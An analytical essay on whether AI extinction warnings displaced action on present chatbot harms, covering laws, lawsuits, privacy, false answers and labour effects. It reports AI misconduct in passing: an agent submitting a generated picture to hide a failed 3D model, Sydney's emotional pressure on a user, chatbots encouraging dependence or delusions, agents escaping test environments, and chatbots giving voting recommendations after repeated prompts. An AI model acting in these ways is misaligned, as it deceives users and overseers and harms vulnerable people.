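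Fear of extinction isn't the only possible explanation for that difference. American law already banned discrimination in housing and employment, whether or not a computer was involved, while no law required anyone to report a model that could copy itself. A president also can't create new consumer rights by order the way Congress can by law. The order also built on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House had published in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. The warnings of 2023 may have given officials already working on bias a better opportunity to act. Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had complained in October 2023 that talk of hypothetical dangers shifts legislative attention away from existing harms, but she called the order quite comprehensive.

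President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office and less than fifteen months after it was issued (NIST, *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). A new order (Federal Register, 2025) required officials to review everything that agencies had done under the old one. The reports on powerful models and the promises to consumers lost their basis on the same day. The new administration discarded both concerns, whereas one should have gained when the other lost if they had been competing for the government's favour.

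Congress passes so few laws that limited time matters most there. In autumn 2023 the Senate's majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held nine private forums on AI for senators. One was about "doomsday scenarios". Five others dealt mainly with work; uses in fields such as health care and criminal justice; elections; privacy and liability; and copyright. Extinction was thus on the Senate's programme but did not dominate it. No broad AI law followed on any of these subjects. In May 2025, however, Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Hanna and Bender had named deepfake pornography among the harms that they said talk of extinction was crowding out.

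### Brussels and Sacramento

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, but the European Commission had proposed it in April 2021, before most people had heard of language models, so much of it reflects older concerns. The act bans systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting their age or disability. It sets strict rules for software used in hiring, lending and policing, and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine.

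After ChatGPT's release, legislators added rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful ones, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. The code of practice that explains these duties names four such risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Harmful manipulation could also cover a chatbot that manipulates large numbers of its users today.

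So Europe added new rules to the old ones instead of replacing them. Negotiators spent much of late 2023 arguing about general-purpose models, and their other major dispute was over police use of facial recognition. If speculative fears displaced concrete concerns in the European law, it most likely happened in those weeks, because the governments that wanted exemptions for their police forces got many of them. But those governments had sought the exemptions since well before the warnings of 2023, and France, Germany and Italy were also resisting binding rules on the biggest models, so both sets of rules had powerful opponents.

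In 2024 California did the opposite of what the critics feared. Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, a catastrophic-risk bill that would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to adopt safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down. Swoboda and colleagues recount that Newsom feared the bill would burden California's companies and slow innovation. He also objected that it overlooked smaller, specialised models, which might prove just as dangerous. This objection is close to the distraction argument, and it helped to defeat the bill.

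### Two kinds of law in 2025

A year later Newsom signed one law of each kind, two weeks apart, and New York also passed both kinds within the year.

| Law | Signed | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| New York's law on AI companions | 2025, with the state budget | Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect and respond to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. |
| California's SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report critical incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. |
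| California's SB 243 | 13 October 2025 | Operators of companion chatbots must have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide. For users they know to be minors, they must block sexual material, disclose that the chatbot isn't human and suggest a break every three hours. |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. |

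The laws on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, are not particularly severe. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, which is far short of extinction. It mainly requires companies to disclose what they are doing. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, whereas SB 243, California's law on present harms, also lets injured users sue.

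On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed another important chatbot bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless the companies could show that certain harms were not foreseeable. He thought such broad restrictions might lead to a total ban on minors using the technology. The veto isn't a good example for the critics, because he doesn't seem to have made it to free up time for catastrophic risk. He had already signed SB 53, and California's governor deals with hundreds of bills every autumn. Richards and colleagues are surely right that a legislature's capacity is limited, but four laws in two states within a year don't seem to have reached that limit.

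### A hundred chatbot bills

State legislators took up chatbot regulation in much greater numbers in 2026. According to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), they introduced about 100 chatbot bills in 34 states. Governors had signed 16 by the end of July, and ten of those contain special provisions for minors. JCOTS counted only chatbot bills, so its figures don't show how that number compares with the number of bills on catastrophic risk. But they make it difficult to argue that fear of extinction has kept states from dealing with harms to users.

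Connecticut, Colorado, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Oregon and Washington modeled bills on California's SB 243. Most would require chatbots to disclose regularly that they aren't human, require operators to refer people in a crisis to help, and bar chatbots from posing as licensed medical professionals. Many would also make operators publish annual safety figures and limit features designed to keep young people talking.

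By August 2026, Congress had considered several federal bills on the subject without passing any into law. JCOTS describes four.

| Bill | Status in August 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Introduced | Companies would have to verify ages and keep minors off AI companions. Chatbots could not claim to be human or encourage minors to harm themselves. |
| CHATBOT Act | Introduced | Companies could not advertise a chatbot in a way that implies it has a professional licence. |
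| SAFE BOTs Act | Introduced | Chatbots would have to tell minors that they aren't human and suggest breaks. The government would run a four-year study of their effects on minors' mental health, and states could not regulate the same matters. |
| Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act | Passed by the House of Representatives | Similar disclosures and breaks, crisis information for minors, and wider rules for online platforms. |

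Some politicians and campaigners work on both dangers. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. A month earlier they had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers submit advanced models to government tests for dangers that include loss of control. Encode, a campaign group that helped sponsor both SB 1047 and SB 53, also advised JCOTS on its chatbot report. These are only a few examples, but they count against the idea that anyone who works on catastrophic risks must neglect children who use chatbots.

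The count of state bills is limited evidence because JCOTS stopped counting at the end of July, before Coxon's resignation brought warnings of extinction to their largest audience yet. Legislators will return to chatbots and catastrophic risk in 2027. If the critics are right, chatbot bills should then become fewer or weaker in states that take up catastrophic risk, compared with states that don't.

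### Why bills passed, shrank or failed

In 2026, legislators had a clearer reason to act on chatbots than on extinction risk, because families had sued over the deaths of relatives who used chatbots. A chatbot's messages can serve as evidence, and a court can identify the company and the victim. Pennsylvania's medical board was able to sue Character.AI because a chatbot called Emilie had presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry". Since nobody can sue over human extinction, supporters of laws on frontier models have to persuade legislators with forecasts, laboratory tests and near misses.

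Individual cases are still weaker evidence than they may seem in a hearing. JCOTS found little scientific evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population, although a growing number of studies find that such harm is more common among people who use chatbots. It recommended legislation anyway because of what had happened with social media, where states waited years for conclusive research while companies withheld the relevant data and made voluntary promises that did little good. This precautionary argument has the same basic form as Price's case for taking extinction seriously, but it involves identifiable victims and a much smaller disaster.

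Lobbying explains some of the weakness of the laws that passed. Several advocacy groups that had supported SB 243 withdrew their endorsement after legislators changed it at the industry's request, for instance by exempting smart speakers and video games. JCOTS reports that some analysts fear the long list of exemptions could exclude mainstream chatbots, and that phrases such as "reasonable efforts" have no clear definition. Attorneys general, who enforce most of these laws, often have too few staff. These weaknesses can be explained without assuming that science-fiction fears distracted legislators, since companies that sell companion chatbots have an obvious interest in weak rules whatever anyone believes about superintelligence.

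Business interests also affected Europe's timetable. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk software, citing unfinished technical standards and the cost of compliance. Those duties cover hiring, credit and many of the other areas where the critics of 2023 had listed present harms.

In the United States, the most important political obstacle has been federal pre-emption, which means that national rules override state ones. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order to discourage states from passing burdensome AI laws. He criticised Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination in particular, saying it might force models to give false answers. This came ten months after the British government dropped bias from its institute's remit. Officials in neither country said they were doing this to make room for work on extinction risk,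 and Trump's order also threatened state laws on frontier models.

The order exempted child safety, and JCOTS reports that several states concentrated on minors for that reason. Yet JCOTS found documented emotional harm among adults as well as children, and concluded that the danger comes from the technology and its design, whether or not a company markets it as a companion. A state that follows the exemption may require breaks and tighter privacy settings for a 17-year-old but give an equally dependent 18-year-old only a notice that the chatbot isn't human.

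## Harms to chatbot users: when they were known and when anyone acted

Legislatures are slow to act on most subjects, so the date of a law is weak evidence of whether anyone neglected a problem. Lawsuits, regulators' orders and companies' own fixes usually come sooner. For harms to chatbot users, the dates of these responses can be compared with the months when warnings of extinction were most prominent. The earliest famous case, a columnist's conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, raised both concerns in one evening.

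### Two readings of Sydney

On 14 February 2023, Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* spent two hours chatting with the new Bing chatbot, which Microsoft had opened to a small group of testers. Roose (2023), in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, admitted that he had pushed it. He brought up Carl Jung's "shadow self", the part of the mind that people hide, and asked the chatbot for an unfiltered account of its own. It said it wanted, among other things, to be free, powerful and alive. After about an hour it began calling itself Sydney, Microsoft's code name for it, and declared that it loved him. For most of the next hour it kept returning to the subject and insisted that he was unhappily married. When Roose asked for help buying a rake, it gave sensible advice and then went back to talking about love.

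The transcript better supports readers who saw a product that Microsoft had tested too little, and that put emotional pressure on a user, than those who saw a machine that wanted to be alive. Roose had asked for the dark wishes, and just before giving them the chatbot had described itself as "just a chat mode" that probably lacked human emotions. He had not asked for the declarations of love, and his objections did not stop them.

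Roose drew on both readings. He knew the chatbot was not sentient and guessed that it might be imitating novels in which an AI seduces a human, but he still lost sleep over it. He no longer thought factual errors were the biggest problem with such systems. He now worried both that they would learn to influence people and that they might one day carry out dangerous acts of their own.

The idea of a living machine made for more striking headlines than the view of the chatbot as a product. *The New York Times* put the exchange on its front page and titled the transcript with the chatbot's wish to be alive. Fortune used the same words early on 17 February, in Pringle's *‘I want to be alive’* (2023). Less than five hours later, it published Pringle's *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is becoming a pushy pick-up artist* (2023), which came closer to treating the chatbot as a product. Dazed raised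 the possibility of "a sentient superintelligence" in the subheading of *Who hurt you, AI Bing?*. These are memorable examples, not a sample. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, a study of 18,032 articles from 2022 to 2024, found that descriptions of language models as minds were present but not dominant.

Several people objected at once. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted by VentureBeat, begged journalists to "stop anthropomorphizing these systems". The journalist Benj Edwards, whom Willison (2023) quoted on the day Roose's column appeared, thought it "deeply manipulative" to give people the impression that Bing had feelings. Kapoor and Narayanan warned in *People keep anthropomorphizing AI* that users who imagine a mind behind a misbehaving chatbot will find it more disturbing, and may be more inclined to act on its harmful suggestions.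 In March, a philosopher writing in Fortune (2023) called machine sentience a red herring and expected users to seek advice on major decisions from Sydney, and perhaps to grow attached to it. Concern about emotional dependence had therefore appeared in print within a month. But even these writers had to spend much of their space explaining that the chatbot was not conscious.

Microsoft treated the episode as a product fault. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that the length of the conversation might have contributed, and by 17 February the company had limited chats to five replies. It could have acted sooner, since the chatbot had unsettled users months before the launch, according to *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023).

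Scott's remark about length turned out to matter more than whether Sydney was alive. In August 2025, on the day a family sued it over their son's death, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Microsoft had understood the problem well enough in 2023 to limit the length of chats within three days, though critics could plausibly argue that journalists captivated by the idea of a living machine missed it. Companies that allowed long chats afterwards had the information, but they also had commercial reasons to allow them, because long chats keep customers. Roose reported a year later, in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*, that the complaint he heard most was that chatbots had become boring.

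### Three harms and their dates

| Harm | Early report | First official action | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence and self-harm | A Belgian newspaper reports a user's death, 28 March 2023 | Italy restricts the companion app Replika, February 2023; the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) questions seven companies, September 2025 | Nine US states and many families are suing OpenAI |
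| Privacy | A fault exposes ChatGPT users' data, 20 March 2023 | Italy restricts ChatGPT, 30 March 2023 | American suits over children's data |
| False answers | OpenAI's launch notice, 30 November 2022 | A New York judge fines two lawyers and their firm, June 2023 | Chatbots get about one in seven answers on voting rules wrong |

Officials responded at different speeds. Italian officials acted on privacy within ten days, in the same week that the press discovered the pause letter. American federal officials took almost two and a half years after the Belgian report to question companies about companion chatbots.

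### Emotional dependence and self-harm

The man whose death *La Libre* reported was in his thirties and had two children. He had become extremely anxious about climate change and had confided for six weeks in Eliza, a chatbot on the app Chai. His widow believed he would still be alive without it. Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation called the case a serious precedent, and the company behind the app added a message about crisis help. The press began covering the pause letter the day after *La Libre*'s report.

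Critics find the timing telling because a hypothetical extinction attracted far more attention than one reported death. But in February 2023 Italy's data protection authority had already ordered Replika's maker to stop processing Italian users' data, because of the risks to children and emotionally fragile people. The company was later fined €5 million, according to *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026). So at least one regulator knew of the danger and had the legal means to act before anyone signed the letter.

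American officials acted after families sued. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of its chatbots. Texas's attorney general began investigating the company two months later. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. OpenAI denied causing his death. On 11 September, 16 days after the Raines filed, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI and Meta, to explain how they measured and limited the effects of companion chatbots on children. Another prompt was a Reuters report in August that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with minors.

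Talk of extinction may explain some of this delay. The FTC opened its inquiry in a year when extinction warnings had a fairly small audience, as one would expect if those warnings had delayed action in 2023. But three other causes explain the dates at least as well.

Harms to chatbot users were less visible in 2023 partly because there were fewer users. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million two years later. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The same percentage in 2023 would have been 150,000 people, which is still too many to justify ignoring the harm. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since many people must already have been distressed before they used it.

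Outsiders also had very little evidence. Only OpenAI could have calculated that percentage, and it published nothing similar until after the Raines sued. In the Belgian case, the public evidence was a widow's account and the messages she showed to a newspaper. A regulator who wanted to act in April 2023 would have had one death to cite, which involved a fairly obscure app and had other possible causes.

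The law was a third obstacle. American websites generally aren't liable for what their users post, and nobody knew whether courts would extend this protection to text that a company's own model generates. Character.AI also argued that its chatbots' output was protected speech. In May 2025 the judge in the Garcia case declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of the claims proceed. The Raines sued OpenAI three months later, and seven more suits against the company followed in November. Lawyers decide whether to take a case partly by its chance of surviving, so the ruling probably affected the pace of lawsuits more than anything the AI companies' leaders said about extinction.

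In spring 2023 the critics themselves also mostly left users' attachment to chatbots off their lists of harms, which ranged from data theft to biased software. Attachment was therefore neglected partly because critics were focused on other present harms.

Pressure on the companies has grown quickly since. Character.AI stopped minors from having open-ended conversations in November 2025, several states passed chatbot laws, and Mills counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases against companion platforms. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits by eight more states on 14 October. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) reports that by December, a suit over the death of a 15-year-old boy was one of 33 coordinated cases against the company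 in California. These suits contain allegations, and a court may still find that a chatbot played no part in a particular death.

The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of advertising its products as safe when they were not. Their examples include chatbots that failed to discourage suicide, gave dangerous medical advice or encouraged delusions. They treat flattery and imitated emotion as evidence that the company set out to make users dependent. The complaints also cite "rogue" agents and the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous systems. As evidence that OpenAI's reassurances were a façade, the states cite an unfulfilled promise to spend more computing power on safety research. That appears to be the company's pledge of July 2023, which was about controlling a future superintelligence rather than protecting people who use chatbots now.

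The states sued five weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation gave warnings of extinction their largest audience. The warnings clearly didn't stop the lawsuit, but the lawyers must have begun work long before, so the dates can't show whether alarm about extinction helped or hindered the decision to sue.

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that its newest investigation, begun that summer, was examining OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Both that report and the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) mentioned the investigation alongside the agents that had escaped their test environments. The FTC has not disclosed enough to show whether alarm about control has helped or hurt chatbot users. It has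 helped if those incidents gave the agency a reason to examine chatbots more broadly, but it has displaced work on a present harm if the agency's staff now study runaway agents instead of companion chatbots.

### Privacy

On 20 March 2023 a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed payment details of about 1.2 per cent of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. On 30 March the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The authority cited the leak and said that the company had no adequate legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, that ChatGPT gave false information about people, and that nothing prevented young children from using it. OpenAI blocked access from Italy and restored it on 28 April after adding clearer notices, an age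 check and a way for users to keep their conversations out of training.

The Italian order is the strongest single case against the claim that talk of doom kept officials from acting. It came eight days after the date on the pause letter and one day after the press began covering the letter. The Italians had already treated Replika the same way in February, so they evidently didn't need the general alarm to encourage them.

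Italy had the General Data Protection Regulation, the European privacy law in force since 2018, and an authority with the power to issue urgent orders. The United States had no comparable federal law. The warnings reached Washington and Rome in the same week, yet the FTC did not send OpenAI detailed questions about leaked data and false statements until July. Because both governments heard the same warnings, differences in law and in regulators' habits probably explain the difference in speed better than the warnings do. The comparison is imperfect because the warnings came mostly from English-speaking countries and may have preoccupied American officials more.

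Italy issued its order quickly but did not fine OpenAI until December 2024. The fine was €15 million, and the company said it would appeal. Children's data is still in dispute. Bernard and Hendrix report that a mother and her two children proposed a class action over it on 13 October 2026. They also report that the eight states accuse OpenAI of collecting such data without proper consent or adequate age checks. The Italian authority had raised the issue of age checks three and a half years earlier, so the problem was already known. It has persisted while public interest in extinction rose and fell several times.

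### False answers

In May 2023, two New York lawyers in a case against the airline Avianca were found to have filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One had asked the chatbot whether a case was real and believed its answer that it was. *The New York Times* reported the story three days before the extinction statement. On 22 June the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, and other judges soon began requiring lawyers to disclose or check any use of AI.

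The courts also acted while extinction was in the news, but against the people who had relied on the chatbot. Holding a company responsible was much harder. A radio host in Georgia sued OpenAI in June 2023 because ChatGPT had falsely described him as an embezzler. He lost in May 2025, partly because OpenAI warns users that the chatbot makes mistakes and the journalist who received the false answer hadn't believed it. Fining lawyers has not stopped AI-invented material from reaching the courts. By late 2025 the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had collected more than 500 such cases worldwide.

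Election questions allow a rough comparison of chatbot answers over time. In January 2024 the AI Democracy Projects (2024) gathered about 50 experts, including election officials, to judge how five models answered voters' questions. The experts rated half of the answers inaccurate, the organisers wrote in the Las Vegas Sun. In September 2026 *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported a study in which nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated.

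A larger test followed in October. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, Gardner (2026) describes how researchers working for her non-profit, Innovating for the Public Good, asked seven chatbots and AI search tools common questions taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions. The project covered 63 close races and had collected 151,872 answers by then.

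| What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Answers on voting procedure with an outdated or wrong fact | 13.9% |
| Answers on voting procedure that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline | 5.9% |
| Answers to all questions with at least one clear factual error | 5.1% |
| Voting questions in Spanish that got a refusal, an error or no answer | 32% |
| The same questions in English | 14% |

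About two in five of the wrong answers on procedure were therefore serious enough to make someone lose their vote. The fall from half to 13.9 per cent since 2024 probably reflects some real improvement, but the two tests used different questions, models and judges, so comparing them doesn't give a reliable rate of progress.

The results varied more by company than by question. Claude was wrong or outdated on one voting question in three, Microsoft's Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. Seven products are too few to establish a link between a company's warnings about AI and its chatbot's accuracy, though critics will notice that the highest of these error rates belongs to Anthropic, whose chief executive had spent the autumn warning about runaway AI. Copilot did almost as badly, although Microsoft's leaders talk much less about extinction, and ChatGPT did considerably better even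 though OpenAI's chief executive signed the extinction statement. Anthropic objected that the researchers had reached Claude partly through its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been off. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that the researchers compared that interface with the public website and found similar answers.

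NPR, the American public broadcaster, published the results on 2 November, the day before the midterm elections, along with its own test. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, tested five chatbots with three imaginary New York voters. All five at first declined to recommend candidates. After two or three more prompts, often mentioning that the voter was in a hurry, four of them produced lists for the liberal and the conservative voter. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic found that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01 per cent of American conversations with Claude in one week of September.

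A high error rate also doesn't prove that chatbots leave voters worse informed overall. The AI Security Institute found that people who looked up political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as people who used a search engine. Learning about party policies doesn't make up for missing the registration deadline because of a wrong answer, but the finding does weaken the broader fear that chatbots make the public ignorant.

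The distraction of science-fiction fears explains little of this history. OpenAI admitted the problem on the day it launched ChatGPT, courts punished careless lawyers within seven months, and researchers tested chatbots before both national elections that followed. The errors have persisted mainly because they are hard to remove from systems that generate plausible text, and because a company seldom pays when a user believes a false answer. The states' claim that OpenAI wrongly called its product "trustworthy and reliable" may change that.

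### Talk of machine minds and misplaced trust

Warnings of extinction could also harm users directly, as Gebru, Bender and their co-authors feared when they objected to phrases such as "powerful digital minds". This would happen only if a warning made people see a mind in the chatbot they use, and seeing a mind made them rely on it or grow attached to it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, the September 2026 review, collects much evidence about reliance and attachment, but very little about the effect of public warnings.

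The review describes a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming in which people who credited ChatGPT with knowledge, memory and reasoning were more likely to take its advice. People who credited it with emotions were, if anything, slightly less likely to take its advice, and those who believed it was conscious were no more likely to. Calling a chatbot "scarily intelligent" may therefore do more to make people trust its false answers than saying it "wants to be alive". Warnings of extinction usually stress intelligence, so the finding supports Gebru and colleagues' concern. But the study found only an association, and people may think a chatbot is knowledgeable because it has given them good advice before.

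People also over-rely on AI when nobody suggests it has a mind. Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and let them consult an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Faulty advice made participants less accurate than people who had no assistant, yet consulting the assistant made them more confident. Shaw and Nave did not vary how human-like the assistant seemed, so their result can't show whether a more human-like one would have done more harm.

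Belief in a chatbot's feelings matters more for attachment. Laestadius and colleagues studied 582 posts about mental health from an online forum for Replika users and found people who felt obliged to look after the chatbot's supposed needs, sometimes ahead of their own. People who post about mental health there are not typical users, so the posts can't show how common this is. Zhang and colleagues studied 1,131 users of Character.AI and found that those who used it for companionship had lower well-being, especially if they used it heavily, though this may be because lonely people are more likely to seek a companion there.

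The impression that a chatbot has a mind most likely comes from the products. VentureBeat's writer, who admitted finding it hard not to anthropomorphise Sydney, pointed out that it had a name, wrote in the first person and ended its messages with emojis. OpenAI's staff noticed early testers of its voice mode telling the model things like "This is our last day together". A companion app that someone talks to every evening encourages them to imagine a mind far more than an occasional article about superintelligence does. The article might even have the opposite effect, since a reader who fears AI may trust it less.

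To distinguish between these possibilities, researchers could randomly assign people to read a warning about superintelligence, a plain description of how chatbots work, or nothing, and then give everyone a quiz with help from a chatbot that is sometimes wrong. If those who read the warning accepted more of the wrong answers than the other groups did, that would support Gebru and colleagues' claim. For now, according to the review, the causal role of human-like descriptions is unproven.

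There is better support for Gebru and colleagues' other point, that such language shifts blame from the builders to the machine. The review cites an experiment by Petersen and Almor in which describing an AI system as an agent or as an instrument changed how people divided responsibility for harm between the system and its creators. A company might benefit if the public thinks its chatbot "went rogue". The eight states that complained of rogue agents in October 2026 still named OpenAI as the defendant.

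## How the warnings of 2023 have turned out

Much of the critics' case is that the feared dangers were "speculative". In AI Snake Oil, Kapoor and Narayanan applied that word to all three dangers they found in the pause letter, and paired each with a harm they considered real. More than three years later, both lists can be roughly checked. The signatories asked questions and gave no dates, so the only test is whether what they feared has happened or come closer. The verdicts below are as of early December 2026.

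| Warning of 2023 | Who gave it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over all jobs | Pause letter | Still a forecast, but less far-fetched than it was |
| Machines flood people with propaganda | Pause letter | Propaganda is cheaper to make, with little measured effect on elections |
| Nobody can reliably control the most powerful systems | Pause letter | Borne out |
| Humanity loses control of its civilisation, or dies out | Pause letter | Still a forecast |
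| Careless use of chatbots spreads false statements | Critics | Borne out |
| Power moves from workers to companies | Critics | Partly borne out |
| Attackers hijack AI tools | Critics | Borne out |
| A worm spreads through AI assistants | Critics | Shown in a laboratory |
| Models are much less useful than their exam results suggest | Critics | Right in 2023, much less so now |

### Jobs

Call-centre work is the clearest case of an occupation shrinking as chatbots spread. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, from October 2026, puts worldwide employment 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. In the company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight.

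A general downturn would not explain this well. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment kept pace with other office work until ChatGPT's release, then stalled or fell while other office work continued to grow. Chatbots may not be the whole cause, since companies could also have overhired during the pandemic. But answering customers' routine questions is the sort of work chatbots do best.

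The Philippines seems to contradict this. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the country's outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still expanding. That total includes information technology and other business services, so call centres could be shrinking even as the industry grows. AI may also help poorer countries win work from richer ones. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that labour crosses borders more easily when language is less of a barrier. The magazine also cited earlier research finding that automatic translation of eBay listings raised exports by 17.5 per cent. Both explanations may be partly right, since Revelio found that the decline began in high-income countries.

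A fall of 5 per cent in one occupation is far from the end of all jobs. The speed at which AI systems have learned to do paid work is better evidence for the signatories. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that human professionals had completed, including animations, floor plans and data analyses. The typical project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. They gave the same briefs and files to AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps by themselves. Human judges then decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the professional's.

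| Date | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and the November one from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Kapoor and Narayanan's objection to judging models by exam results held up for two and a half years. GPT-4's successors did very well on exams, but in October 2025 the best agent still completed only one in 40 freelance projects. Thirteen months later the best agent completed two in five, so the objection is no longer very reassuring.

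Mazeika and colleagues' index excludes projects that require physical labour, conversation with the client, or a long wait to see whether the work succeeded. Some of the rise by July also came from a better setup, in which the Center for AI Safety gave each worker agent a second agent to criticise its drafts and let Fable 5 spend up to $150 a project. At a success rate of 15.8 per cent, an acceptable result could therefore cost as much as $950 in attempts, while the professionals had charged $633 on average. Somebody also has to check the work for failures. In the July test, one AI model submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, because its actual 3D model was a mess.

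Results are weaker on an employer's own tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. At Anthropic, which uses agents more heavily than almost anyone, agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked in August 2026. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that the company was still hiring, but that junior posts made up a smaller share of its technical vacancies. Human attention had become the bottleneck, since even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their week to read everything their agents wrote.

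The critics feared that power would shift from workers to companies, and evidence from call centres partly supports them. Revelio Labs reports that one large operator, TP, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cuts. Among call-centre workers in middle-income countries who change jobs, about one in nine moves into technical support, software or similar work, where median pay is higher. Half go to other customer-service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Some freelancers may be doing better. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours in projects that involve AI, though one would expect both in such projects.

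The two warnings about work now seem to describe different stages of the same process. The signatories warned about its eventual outcome, while the critics focused on the first people affected.

### Propaganda and persuasion

The letter's fear of a flood of machine-made propaganda has held up less well. Kapoor and Narayanan had replied that writing lies was never the hard part of propaganda, and they tested this in December 2024 in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They reviewed every case that *Wired* had recorded in that year's elections around the world. Half were not meant to deceive, and the other half could have been made cheaply without AI. Kapoor and Narayanan were judging their own prediction, and the list can't include fakes that nobody noticed. Still, a flood large enough to swing elections would probably have left more traces.

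Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, studied a website with ties to Russia before and after it began using OpenAI's models in September 2023. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in an experiment found them as persuasive as the old ones. This bears out the prediction about the supply of propaganda, but it doesn't show that many people read the articles.

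Conversation persuades people more effectively than articles do, which neither side emphasised in March 2023. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had Americans talk to a chatbot about the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. The 3.9-point shift is several times what researchers usually measure for television advertisements. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasion also made its claims less accurate.

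These participants had agreed to take part, and voters may be less patient with a chatbot that lectures them. But the results weaken the critics' best argument, which is that distribution is hard. That is true for a propagandist with a website, but whoever controls a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people already consult can easily reach them. At the time of these experiments, chatbots had been shown to be capable of large-scale political persuasion, but nobody had documented a campaign that used them for it.

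The critics' own warning, that users would believe chatbots' false answers, has come true without qualification. Courts were dealing with such answers within months, and chatbots still get voting rules wrong.

### Hijacked tools

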